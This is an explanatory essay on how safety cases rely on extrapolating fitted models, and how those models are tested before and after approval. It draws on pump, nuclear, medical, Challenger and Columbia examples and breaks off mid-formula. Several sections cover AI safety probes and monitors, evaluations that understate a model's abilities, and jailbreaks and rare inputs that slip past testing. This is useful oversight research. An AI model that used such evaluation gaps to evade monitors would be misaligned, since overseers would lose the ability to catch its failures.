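# Validating safety cases that extrapolate from calibration data, and re-checking them after approval

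## What a safety case is and where it depends on extrapolation

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British companies write them for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft, and some developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have begun to write them too. Often nobody has fully tested the system, because it may be larger than anything its makers have measured, it may have to run for decades, or its worst failures may be too rare or too destructive to try out. The makers then measure what they can, fit a model to the results and use its predictions in place of the missing tests. Someone has to test that model before approving the system and keep testing it afterwards.

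The usual definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), better known as Defence Standard 00-56. It describes "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe "for a given application ...". The ministry has since replaced that issue of the standard, but its current procedure, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), keeps the definition, and AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has adopted it for frontier AI. The standard allows some risk to remain, but the contractor has to show that this risk is tolerable and that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

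A safety case has four parts: a claim about safety, the evidence for it (tests, analyses and records), an argument for why that evidence is enough to establish the claim, and a scope, which sets out the conditions under which the argument holds. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an example for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use. The claim is that the chance of the model causing an event with a thousand or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model could not do such harm even if it tried, because it falls short of a set of capability "red lines". The evidence consists of evaluation results, expert advice on where the red lines belong, and reports from outside red-teamers, who try to break or misuse the system on the developer's behalf. The scope covers how the developer trained the model,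 which safeguards surround it and who has access. Buhl and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and do not claim that such a case would be sound even for near-term systems.

A safety case differs from a folder of test results because it includes an argument that the system is safe, and reviewers are supposed to treat the system as unsafe until that argument convinces them. The scope of the safety case matters just as much here, because it usually covers more than anyone has measured. The developer has to extrapolate to the rest, which means using a fitted model for cases unlike those it was fitted to.

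### Where the practice came from, and who approves what

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries adopted them only after accidents. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 workers in 1974, and two years later a plant at Seveso in Italy released dioxin. European legislation on major industrial hazards followed. In July 1988, the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people on a North Sea oil platform. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case to the regulator for each of their installations.

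*Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992) explains how this new approach differed from the one onshore, where operators of hazardous plants only had to supply certain information. Offshore operators would have to demonstrate that their arrangements were adequate, and the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, would have to accept or refuse the demonstration. Barrell, who ran the regulator's offshore division, thought it inconsistent to demand a demonstration and then decline to judge it. He also agreed with Cullen that the first responsibility lies with the operators, who would learn about their own risks by writing the case.

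The military arrangement is similar. The contractor writes the safety case, and a ministry official called the duty holder has to agree that the evidence is sufficient. Frontier AI has no settled equivalent. Buhl and colleagues propose that the developer write the case, an independent party review it, and a board or a regulator decide. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reports that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and that AISI is not a regulator and depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. That leaves the decision with the developer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes an internal safety review before a model advances to each new stage, with an advisory group and a board committee above it.

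Evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is thin, even in the industries that have used them longest. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed six British industries and found the practice well established. It also reported criticism that safety cases had at times encouraged a tick-box attitude, and called for research into whether they work.

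### From measurement to approval

This example, with invented figures, shows where a safety case depends on extrapolation. A firm wants approval for a 120-kilowatt water pump, larger than any it has built. The danger is that a bearing overheats, because at 125 °C the grease breaks down and the bearing may seize.

The firm measures bearing temperature on five smaller pumps, of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 kilowatts. These are the calibration population, the units whose measurements go into the model. The temperatures lie close to a straight line, and the firm estimates its slope and starting point:

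T = 20 + 0.6 P

where T is the temperature in °C and P the power in kilowatts. This formula is the fitted model. The firm then measures two more pumps, of 25 and 45 kilowatts, which it had left out of the fit, and the formula comes within a degree both times. So the firm has a validated range, the conditions under which it has compared predictions with measurements and found them adequate, and that range runs from about 10 to 50 kilowatts.

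The formula predicts 92 °C at 120 kilowatts. The firm requires every prediction to be at least 25 °C below the temperature at which it expects harm, and this margin puts the limit at 100 °C. The prediction is below the limit, so the regulator approves the pump.

The claim is that the large pump will not overheat, and the evidence is seven measurements. But the argument also assumes that the line stays straight all the way to 120 kilowatts, which none of the seven measurements tests directly. Suppose the true relation bends upward a little, so the correct formula has an extra term, 0.0025 × [(P − 30)² − 200]. At the five calibration pumps this term never exceeds half a degree in either direction, and ordinary measurement error would hide it. At 120 kilowatts it adds almost 20 degrees. The pump runs at about 112 °C, well over its limit, and about half the margin has gone. A prediction interval,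 a range meant to contain the new measurement with a stated probability, would have given no protection if the firm had calculated it assuming a straight line.

Under British defence rules, the contractor is responsible for justifying this step. If a contractor relies on experience with an existing system, the Ministry of Defence expects it to show that the experience applies to the updated one. Standard 00-56 also makes the quantity and quality of evidence depend on the "unfamiliarity of the circumstances", so a prediction far from the measurements should need more support than one close to them.

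### Three kinds of extrapolation

Like the pump firm, an AI developer extrapolates beyond the measured range when it tests a series of small models, fits a curve to their scores and predicts the score of a much larger one. Anyone can check the prediction by building the larger model and measuring it, but that check comes too late if building the model was the step that needed approval. A curve fitted to small models also can't include behaviour that first appears in large ones. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gives "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as the reason AI safety cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. AISI has said that experience with safety cases for less capable models helps, but that many of the details will be different for more capable ones.

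Extrapolating forward in time is a separate problem because even a thoroughly tested unit can change as its bearings wear. In AI, a developer tests today's model and argues that the versions it builds before the next test will stay under the same danger line. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues handles this with a buffer. Their hypothetical developer allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps), plus some further training, and must prepare a new safety case once the model has used up the buffer. The size of this buffer is a forecast of progress. If progress is twice as fast as expected, a one-year buffer lasts six months, and the developer can discover this only by measuring.

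The third kind of extrapolation reaches events or harms that nobody has observed. For example, a developer sees no catastrophic answer in ten thousand test queries and has to make a claim about the billions that real users will send. Unlike the pump firm, which could fit a line to its temperature data, the developer has no failures to fit. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "black swans" for inputs that cause such failures and are rare enough to escape the evaluation but common enough to turn up in use. If one query in a million triggers the failure, ten thousand random test queries will miss it 99 times out of 100, while a billion real ones will trigger it about a thousand times. This calculation assumes that the test queries resemble the real ones, and they may not. The paper points out that users may collectively put far more effort than the evaluators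 did into jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards.

One safety case can depend on all of these at once. A developer arguing that a new, larger model is safe to open to the public for a year needs the curve and the forecast to hold, and needs rare failures to be rarer than its tests could establish.

### Proxy measures

The pump firm recorded temperature as a proxy measure, which is a quantity that people can test in place of a harm they cannot test directly. For bearings, the inference from proxy to harm is short because engineers can heat grease until it fails. But a developer cannot let a biological attack go ahead to find out whether a model would help someone carry it out.

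Clymer and colleagues describe how an argument from proxies works in AI. A red team lists the ways that users or the model itself might cause the harm. It then designs proxy tasks so that a model that fails them could not carry out anything on the list. The developer trains the model on those tasks to bring out whatever ability it has, then shows that it still fails them.

For the conclusion to follow, the dangerous plan must require the ability that the task measures. If the plan can work without that ability, failure on the task proves little. The extra training must also draw out the model's full ability, or the score will understate it. Finally, the red team must come close to matching the ingenuity of everyone who will later use the model, which Clymer and colleagues admit could be difficult to justify. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the model will look safer than it is.

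Extrapolation makes this worse. A developer that predicts a larger model's proxy score needs the curve to stay accurate at the larger size, and also needs the score to relate to harm in the same way, even though the larger model may be able to cause the harm in ways the smaller ones could not. The safety margin is also hard to interpret. If a model scores ten percentage points below a red line on a proxy task, nobody can tell whether that margin is wide or narrow until someone knows how scores relate to harm.

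### Why approval does not settle the matter

An approver judges a system in its current state, for the use its makers describe, based on what is known at the time, and all of these can change. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official review into the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, described the years before the loss in a speech to the nuclear industry. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had caused no alarm because people had come to regard them as normal. From the late 1990s the air force flew the Nimrods much harder, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. The aircraft were ageing, maintenance was getting more difficult, and their retirement date kept moving back. An outsourced safety case followed in 2004–05 and produced a large amount of paperwork. Information about the leaks, the heavier flying and the age of the fleet was therefore already available when work on the safety case began.

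The rules are meant to prevent this. Barrell told the offshore industry that operators would have to keep updating a safety case to match what actually happened on the platform. Standard 00-56 requires the contractor to assess changes to the system and changes outside it, and to collect data from use. If the data might refute the safety case, the contractor must find out whether they do. If they do, the contractor must act to make the system safe and update the case.

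AI systems change in the same respects, but faster. Developers retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and users put it to uses that nobody tested. Knowledge about a model can also change while the model stays the same. For example, someone may find a better way of prompting it and discover an ability that the evaluation missed. In that case, the safety case was already wrong when it was approved, but only later work could reveal the error.

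Feakins and colleagues complain that most writing on AI safety cases concentrates on the moment of deployment, whereas engineers in older industries start the safety case when development starts and maintain it until they scrap the system. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, not because test flights succeeded. This complaint is fair for much of the literature, but less so for Buhl and colleagues, whose safety case sketch includes a condition under which it expires. Clymer and colleagues also recommend that auditors keep investigating whether a safety case still holds and revoke the certification if evidence emerges against it.

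## Testing a fitted model before approval

Before a regulator approves the 120-kilowatt pump, someone has to decide how far to trust the formula T = 20 + 0.6 P. Engineers divide that work into verification, calibration and validation. Verification means checking that a program correctly computes what its authors intended. For the pump, an engineer would redo the arithmetic and check that nobody had entered the power in watts instead of kilowatts. Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches measurements, which is how the firm arrived at 0.6 and 20. Validation means comparing the model's predictions with measurements not used in the calibration, taken under conditions that resemble the intended use.

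A good fit to calibration data does not validate a model. A curve with five adjustable parameters will pass exactly through the temperatures of all five calibration pumps, whatever those temperatures are, so the match is no evidence about a sixth pump. Verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, can't replace validation either, because the equations may be wrong. Likewise, a developer that predicts a large AI model's score from the scores of small ones must check that its grading script marks answers correctly, fit the curve, and then test the curve on models that it left out of the fit.

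### Choosing which cases to hold out

Testers usually get held-out data by setting some cases aside at random. Almost every case chosen this way has neighbours on both sides that stay in the fit, so the test measures interpolation, which is how well the model fills gaps between known points. The pump firm's test on two extra pumps had this weakness because both fell inside the calibration range, where the hidden bend is too slight to notice. The line would still have passed with twenty more pumps of similar size.

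The firm would have learned more by holding out its largest pumps. A line fitted to only the 10-, 20- and 30-kilowatt pumps predicts 48.4 °C at 50 kilowatts, about two degrees below the true curve's 50.5 °C. This error is in the dangerous direction because the pump runs hotter than predicted. If the thermometers are typically off by half a degree, chance alone could occasionally produce an error this large, so the firm should treat it as a warning rather than proof that the true relationship is curved.

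The distance of the extrapolation matters too. Going from 30 to 50 kilowatts multiplies the power by 1.7, but the firm wants approval to go from 50 to 120, a factor of 2.4. To test an extrapolation that large, it would have to fit only the pumps up to 20 kilowatts. It has two of those, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly. Testing a longer extrapolation always leaves less data for the fit, so a firm with few measurements may have to build an intermediate pump before it can test the prediction properly.

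To test a model that extrapolates forward in time, the analyst fits it to data from before a cut-off date and compares its predictions with what happened later. Banks call this backtesting. To test a model that extrapolates to harsher conditions, the analyst holds out the hottest days, the heaviest loads or the most determined attackers. The analyst should hold out similar cases together, such as several versions of one AI model, because otherwise the fitted model can predict each one from the others.

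Held-out data can provide an independent test only once. If the firm changes its formula after seeing the 50-kilowatt result, that pump becomes part of the calibration data and can't independently test the new formula. The best protection is to write down the prediction before anyone takes the measurement.

### The prediction interval and what it leaves out

A single predicted number gives an approver no idea of how wrong it might be. For a straight line fitted by least squares, the standard prediction interval for a new measurement at x₀ is:

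ŷ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Sxx)

ŷ is the predicted value, n is the number of measurements in the fit, x̄ is the average of their x-values, and Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of those x-values from x̄. s is the typical scatter of the measurements around the line, and t is a multiplier from a standard table that sets the level of confidence. Under the square root, the 1 allows for scatter in the new measurement, 1/n for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. An error in the slope has a larger effect further from x̄, so the last term grows with the square of the distance from x̄.

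If ten measurements are taken at x = 1, 2, …, 10, then x̄ is 5.5, Sxx is 82.5, and t for 95 percent confidence is 2.31.

| New measurement at | Square-root factor | Interval reaches, either side |
|---|---|---|
| x = 5.5 (the centre) | 1.05 | 2.4 s |
| x = 10 (the edge) | 1.16 | 2.7 s |
| x = 20 (twice the range) | 1.91 | 4.4 s |

The interval at x = 20 is less than twice as wide as the one at the centre, even though x = 20 is far beyond the data. It is this narrow because the formula assumes that the true relation is a straight line. The formula accounts for scatter and for errors in the two parameters, but not for the possibility that the relation is curved.

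For the pumps, this omission would have been enough to mislead the regulator. With five pumps averaging 30 kilowatts, the square-root factor at 120 kilowatts is 3.05 and t is 3.18. If the thermometers are typically off by half a degree, the scatter s is about 0.7 degrees, including a small contribution from the hidden bend. The interval then runs from about 85 to 99 °C, entirely below the 100 °C limit, but the pump actually runs at about 112 °C. More measurements between 10 and 50 kilowatts would narrow the interval around the same wrong prediction, unless they were precise enough to reveal the bend.

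### Coverage checks

If the assumptions behind 95 percent intervals hold, the intervals should contain about 95 of every 100 new measurements. In a coverage check, the analyst computes an interval for each held-out case and counts how many of the intervals contain the measured value.

Small samples limit what the count of hits can establish. If the 95 percent intervals are sound, 16 or fewer of 20 independent held-out measurements will fall inside them less than 2 percent of the time, so that result is good reason to distrust the intervals. But 20 hits out of 20 would not establish that the true coverage is 95 percent, because intervals with only 86 percent coverage would still contain all 20 measurements about one time in twenty.

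The held-out cases also have to include some as far outside the range of the fit as the safety case extrapolates. Suppose 90 of 100 held-out cases lie inside that range and 10 lie far outside it, and the intervals contain 87 of the near cases and 5 of the far ones. Overall coverage is 92 percent, but coverage at the distances the safety case needs is only 50 percent. An analyst should therefore report coverage separately by distance, along with the width of the intervals, since a wide enough interval will contain any result.

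### Predicting larger AI models from smaller ones

AI developers can train many small models cheaply, so they can hold out models by size more easily than most industries can. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, did so for a component that a safety case might well depend on. A safety probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and flags things such as harmful requests. Every new model needs its own probe, and Wu and Wei wanted to predict how well that probe would work before anyone trained it.

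They measured probe error as 1 − AUROC. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen harmful example a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so an error of 0.5 means guessing and 0 means perfect ranking. With plenty of labelled training examples, the error followed a power law:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

where N is the model's size in billions of parameters. For one probe design on the Qwen2.5 family of models, with the task of telling true statements from false ones, A was about 0.15 and α about 0.22. Each doubling of model size then cuts the error by about 14 percent.

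They tested the law by fitting it to the three or more smallest models in a family and predicting the error of the next size up. Across six tasks, two probe designs and three model families, this gave 72 predictions. The baseline was a straight line through the two largest models in the fit, as a practitioner might draw by eye. The power law came within 0.02 of the measured error in 72 percent of cases and the straight line in 54 percent. The law did better when fitted to more model sizes. On Qwen2.5, it came within 0.02 in 7 of 12 cases when fitted to three sizes and in 10 of 12 when fitted to six.

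The other 28 percent of predictions missed by more than 0.02, and 3 percent missed by more than 0.05. These are large misses for probes whose error is often below 0.1. The law's median miss was 19 percent of the measured error, compared with 26 percent for assuming that the next model would have the same error as the largest one already tested. Wu and Wei call this baseline "persistence" and say that predictions one size up have to beat it, because neighbouring sizes differ so little.

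Extrapolating further is a harder test. Wu and Wei also fitted the law to the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and used it to make predictions for the four larger ones.

| Size predicted | Power law within 0.02 | Persistence within 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 64% | 64% |
| 14 billion | 73% | 27% |
| 32 billion | 64% | 27% |
| 72 billion | 73% | 18% |

At the next size up, the law was no more accurate than assuming no change, but at 24 times the largest fitted size it was much more accurate. Each percentage for a single size comes from only 11 predictions, so a difference of nine points is one case. Much of the gain comes from using logarithmic scales. For the two largest models together, the law was within 0.02 in 68 percent of cases, a line through just two models on logarithmic scales in 59 percent, and a line through the unlogged errors in 14 percent. Predictions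 were worse for probes with fewer training labels, with only 39 percent within 0.02 for the same two models.

All these tests used base models, which have not yet had training to follow instructions, whereas a deployed monitor would read an instruction-trained model. When Wu and Wei applied the base-model laws to the instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5, the laws predicted too much error in all 56 comparisons, by 0.084 on average. This mistake was on the safe side, since the probes worked better than predicted, but it was four times the 0.02 tolerance. Holding out models by size could not have revealed it, because the fit and the test both used only base models.

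An average over held-out cases can also hide the result for the case that matters most. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to study how a language model's early training affects what it later gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving puzzles. They fitted a formula to 36 training runs with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. The formula gives the share of puzzles that a model solves at the first attempt.

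In a leave-one-run-out test, the researchers removed one run at a time, refitted the formula for puzzle performance to the other 35, and predicted the missing one. The typical error was 0.019, or about two percentage points. This was an easy test because other runs with the same model size stayed in the fit. The researchers also did not refit a separate formula that predicts how well the early training went, even though its data included models of the size under test.

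Their leave-one-model-size-out test removed every run of one size, including its early-training data, and refitted everything. The error across all runs rose to only 0.024, but it was 0.013, 0.016 and 0.017 for the three smaller models and 0.048 for the largest. Leaving out the 50- or 200-million-parameter model still tests interpolation, because the fit keeps both smaller and larger models. Only the test on the largest model resembles a prediction about a model larger than any yet trained, and its error was about three times that for the smaller models.

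Shen and colleagues treat that 0.048 as their best estimate of the error at the top of the measured range, and as a minimum for predictions beyond it. This is a sensible rule for a safety case too, because a developer whose hardest available rehearsal was off by five percentage points has no basis for claiming better accuracy further out. But the figure comes from one model size, and the error at two billion parameters could be much larger. Two more runs at 410 million parameters, inside the range, also came out better than the formula predicted. If the score had measured a dangerous capability, the formula would have underestimated it.

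The furthest successful extrapolation in this group comes from particle physics. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) fitted a formula to small models that classify the debris of particle collisions, then trained five larger ones with up to 113 times as much computing power as any run in the fit. The formula predicted the training loss, a measure of the model's errors, to within 1 percent for all five. The test is strong because the large models did not exist when they fitted the formula, so nobody could have tuned it to match them.

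A safety case that claims 1 percent accuracy should also report how much the quantity varies across the cases it predicts, as a baseline for judging that accuracy. The five losses measured by Uslu and colleagues all lay between 0.758 and 0.786, so guessing 0.77 every time would have come within about 2 percent. Uslu and colleagues did better, with an average error of 0.26 percent. Their data were not enough to determine whether the loss eventually levels off, and curves that agree over the measured range can diverge beyond it.

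### Procedures from nuclear power and medicine

Nuclear engineers cannot hold out the largest case for testing, because getting that data would mean breaking the main cooling pipe of a full-size reactor. Instead, they run experiments on smaller rigs and use a simulation program, called a code, to predict how the real plant would behave. In 1989, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published code scaling, applicability and uncertainty (CSAU), a 14-step procedure for judging such predictions.

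The analysts first specify one accident scenario and one plant. They then list the physical phenomena that could occur and rank them by their effect on the outcome. Next they freeze the code version so that nobody can adjust it during the assessment. Finally, they assemble the code's documentation and check that its equations can represent the highest-ranked phenomena.

In the middle steps, the analysts choose a set of experiments for comparison and decide how finely to divide the plant into computational cells. They establish how accurately the code reproduces the experiments, then examine whether phenomena in a small rig also govern a large plant and whether the code's errors change with size. In the final steps, they identify the uncertainties in the plant's condition, vary the important inputs across their plausible ranges, and combine the resulting errors into one statement of uncertainty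 about the safety quantity. The first demonstration concerned the peak temperature of the metal around the fuel after a large pipe break, for which US rules set a limit of about 1,200 °C.

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.203, issued in 2005, extends this approach to reactor accidents and operating upsets in general. It has 20 steps in four groups:

- The developers define the purpose of the analysis, the plant and type of event, and the quantities by which they will judge safety. They also identify what the model has to represent and rank the phenomena.
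- They build the base of evidence. This means setting its objectives, working out which physical ratios an experiment must share with the plant, collecting or running experiments, assessing how far a small rig distorts the real process, and estimating measurement error.
- They plan the model, set its structure and add the detailed equations it needs, many of which come from fits to experiments.
- They assess whether the model is adequate, first equation by equation and then as a whole. Both rounds include comparisons with experiments and a check on whether the results carry over to full size. The last step estimates the model's biases and uncertainties.

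If the model turns out to be inadequate, the developers go back to whichever earlier step needs more work.

In both procedures, ranking the phenomena guards against errors that a prediction interval leaves out, because people must ask what might happen at full size that the model does not contain. The ranking depends on expert judgement, and experts can leave something off the list. Frontier AI also lacks the physical theory that nuclear engineers use to determine which ratios a small experiment must preserve. A developer can copy the practice of freezing the evaluation method before the test, but has no comparable way to prove that a small model accurately represents a large one.

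The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a procedure for medical devices, in 2018. It ties the amount of testing to the risk of relying on the model. A manufacturer first states the question it wants to answer, for example whether a hip implant will survive ten years of walking. Next it defines the context of use, which is the model's exact role in answering that question. It then rates the risk by how much the model influences the decision and how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

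The same simulation can therefore need very different support depending on its use. If the manufacturer uses it to pick the weakest implant size and then tests that size in a laboratory, the test could catch a bad prediction before the implant reaches patients. The simulation needs more support if it replaces that test. The manufacturer uses the risk rating to set a goal for each credibility factor. These factors cover verification of the software, quality of the validation experiments, agreement between predictions and results, and relevance of the experiments to the context of use. The manufacturer then gathers the evidence and judges whether it is good enough. If not, it can gather more evidence, improve the model or give the simulation a smaller role.

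V&V 40 leaves the manufacturer to justify how much evidence is enough, so two careful firms could reach different answers. Its treatment of influence would still be useful for AI. A developer might use a scaling curve to decide when to schedule dangerous-capability tests, or to argue that it can skip them. The same curve needs far better validation for the second use.

### The San Onofre steam generators

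Designers of the steam generators at a nuclear plant in California applied a model to a configuration that it did not fit. In a steam generator, hot radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils clean water outside them. The flow across the tubes makes them vibrate. Above a certain speed, the flow can add energy to the vibration faster than damping removes it, so the vibration grows. Engineers call this fluid-elastic instability.

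Southern California Edison chose Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in 2004 to build replacement steam generators for the two reactors at San Onofre. Mitsubishi calculated the flow with a program called FIT-III and the vibration with one called FIVATS. According to an NRC letter to Mitsubishi, FIT-III gave flow speeds for the wide gaps between tubes, but FIVATS needed speeds for the narrow gaps, and the company failed to convert them. The same flow moves faster through a narrower gap, so the vibration analysis used speeds that were too low, and the design went ahead based on that analysis.

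Unit 3 returned to power with its new generators in February 2011. On 31 January 2012, a control-room alarm indicated a leak. The NRC's inspection report, *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012), explains that tubes had been vibrating against one another and wearing through. The leak was about 75 gallons a day, half of what the licence allowed, and exposed the public to a negligible dose of radiation. But when Edison pressure-tested 129 tubes in Unit 3, eight failed. The inspectors concluded that modelling errors had left the design without enough margin against fluid-elastic instability.

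Checks at several points could have caught the problem. The missing conversion was a failure of verification, and an engineer would have found it by tracing one flow speed by hand from FIT-III into FIVATS. Validation would have compared the calculated speeds with measurements from a similar tube bundle, or at least with the results of a program already tested on one. The NRC's follow-up report, *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2013), found that Mitsubishi had not properly adjusted the speeds for the triangular arrangement of the tubes. It also records that Edison's staff repeatedly questioned the use of FIT-III and then accepted the design, and that Mitsubishi did not rigorously evaluate all of its own consultants' concerns.

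The tests on the finished generators could not make up for this. Mitsubishi pressure-tested them with water, and another company, AREVA, inspected the tubes with an electromagnetic method. These tests can find leaks and flaws in the metal, but neither reproduces the flow of steam across the tubes at full power.

Operating experience gave no warning either. The tubes vibrated in the plane of their U-shaped bends. Laboratories had demonstrated that kind of instability, but nobody had seen it in a working steam generator before San Onofre, according to the EPRI Journal (2018), from the electricity industry's research institute. An engineer who listed and ranked the possible phenomena, as CSAU requires, could still have found it in the laboratory literature.

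The damage had other causes besides the modelling error. Southern California Edison blamed fast-moving steam, a high proportion of vapour, and too little contact force between the tubes and the bars meant to steady them. Unit 2 had generators of similar design but suffered much milder damage, and the inspectors thought manufacturing differences might explain why. So with correct flow speeds, the model would have exposed the thin margin, but might not have predicted how badly each unit would wear.

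Edison then proposed to restart Unit 2, and its case again relied on a model, which assumed that a thin film of fluid between the tubes and the bars would damp the vibration. NRC inspectors asked whether the assumption held for these bars at low frequencies, and their questions led to new experiments in Canada and Japan. After seeing the results, Edison decided it had to revise its assessments. It had not finished when it announced in June 2013 that both reactors would close permanently.

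## Predictions outside the measured range

A formula can match every measurement and still have the wrong shape outside the measured range, as the pump firm's straight line did. Engineers call this model-form error, and an ordinary prediction interval does not account for it.

### Curves that fit equally well

Suppose a developer uses one AI model to monitor conversations for harmful requests, and larger monitors miss fewer of them. The developer has tested monitors with 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It wants to deploy one with 256 billion, and its safety case requires that this monitor miss no more than 6 percent. Two formulas fit the results, where N is the size in billions of parameters and M is the percentage missed (the figures are invented):

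Curve A: M = 20 · N^(−0.25)

Curve B: M = 6 + 14 · N^(−0.4)

| Size (billions) | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 16.8% | 16.6% |
| 4 | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| 8 | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| 64 | 7.1% | 8.7% |
| 256 | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The curves differ by at most about 0.2 percentage points at the four measured sizes, but at 256 billion parameters curve A meets the requirement and curve B fails it. Curve B levels off at 6 percent, so if it is correct, no monitor of any size will get below the limit.

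More data of the same kind would help only slowly. If each measurement is typically off by half a point, the developer would have to repeat the whole set about a dozen times to distinguish the difference in shape from noise. This estimate assumes that the errors are independent. If every test uses the same questions and a few of them have wrong labels, all the monitors will appear to miss those questions, creating a floor like the one in curve B however often the developer repeats the test. A single measurement at 64 billion parameters would help more, because the curves are 1.6 points apart there.

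When that measurement isn't possible, the developer can at least fit several plausible formulas and report the range of their predictions. Here the range is 5.0 to 7.5 percent, which includes the limit, so the data do not support approval. The range has no stated probability, and it covers only the formulas the developer tried.

### Challenger

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers and managers from NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, held a three-hour teleconference about the next morning's launch of Challenger. The forecast was 31 °F, just below freezing, and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53 °F. Some participants worried that cold O-rings would seal badly.

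*Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) gives an account of the meeting, which Cherry reprints in *Challenger*, a university teaching note. The participants looked at a plot of seven earlier flights on which O-rings had shown heat damage. The coldest of these flights had three damaged O-rings, but the warmest, at 75 °F, had two, and the points made a rough U shape. The participants concluded that the record gave no evidence of a temperature effect.

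The plot left out the 16 flights without damage because the people who drew it thought those flights held no information about temperature. All 16 had launched at 66 °F or warmer.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage | Damaged O-rings per flight, damaged flights only | Damaged O-rings per flight, all flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53–63 °F | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 66–81 °F | 19 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

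Among the damaged flights, cold launches look hardly worse than warm ones. With all 23 flights included, the cold launches average about seven times as many damaged O-rings as the warm ones. The plot left out the undamaged flights, so it could show how bad the damage was when it occurred but not how often it occurred, which the participants needed to know. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called the omission a mistake. Cherry asks whether the participants would have read the plot correctly if the warmest of the seven flights had had one damaged O-ring instead of two. Quite possibly they would have, which suggests that the plot's U shape was weak evidence.

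Some people at the meeting didn't rely on the plot. Roger Boisjoly of Morton Thiokol argued from the physical evidence that temperature mattered, and others wanted to wait until the temperature was above 53 °F. In its final message to NASA, the company acknowledged that colder O-rings would be harder and take longer to seat, but it called the temperature data inconclusive and recommended launching. Hot gas leaked through a joint in the right booster, and the shuttle broke apart with seven people on board.

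Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley later asked what the 23 flights could have told the meeting. They used logistic regression, which relates the probability p that an O-ring suffers damage to the temperature t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b · t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps p between 0 and 1. Fitting the formula to all 23 flights gives a ≈ 5.1 and b ≈ −0.116, so each degree of cooling raises the odds of damage by about 12 percent. The estimated probability of damage to each O-ring is about 26 percent at 53 °F and 82 percent at 31 °F.

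Seven flights had returned despite damage, so the statisticians also estimated the probability that a joint would fail catastrophically. They put it at 13 percent or more at 31 °F, and at 2 percent or more if NASA had waited for 60 °F. They expressed their uncertainty about the 31 °F figure as a probability distribution with a mean of at least 16 percent and a median of at least 13 percent.

These estimates come from a long extrapolation. The forecast temperature was 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch, and all the earlier launches spanned only 28 degrees. Predictions that far outside the data are very uncertain. In a student reanalysis by Jackson, the model predicts damage to about four of the six main O-rings at 36 °F, the temperature Jackson used for the launch, but the 95 percent intervals run from one to all six. The intervals are also valid only if the log-odds of damage stay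 linear in temperature below the range already flown. If the rubber stiffened abruptly near freezing, they would not, and the true risk would be higher than the model predicts.

The 13 percent estimate is therefore a poor measure of the risk, but it was enough to decide whether to launch. For Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, the key question that night was what would have proved it "unsafe to launch". Under a safety case, Morton Thiokol would instead have had to show that the joints were safe at 31 °F, and neither the flight record nor the physics supported that claim.

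### Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. The foam breached the heat protection on the wing's leading edge, and this breach was the physical cause of the shuttle's loss, according to the official findings reproduced by Spaceflight Now. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth sixteen days after launch, killing its crew of seven. During the flight, engineers had used a formula called Crater to estimate the damage from the foam.

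The report of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, or CAIB, traces Crater to an equation that engineers wrote in 1966 to estimate damage from micrometeoroids. Others adapted it between 1979 and 1985 to predict how deeply debris would penetrate the tiles on the shuttle's underside:

p = K · d · (L/d)^0.45 · (V − V*)^(2/3)

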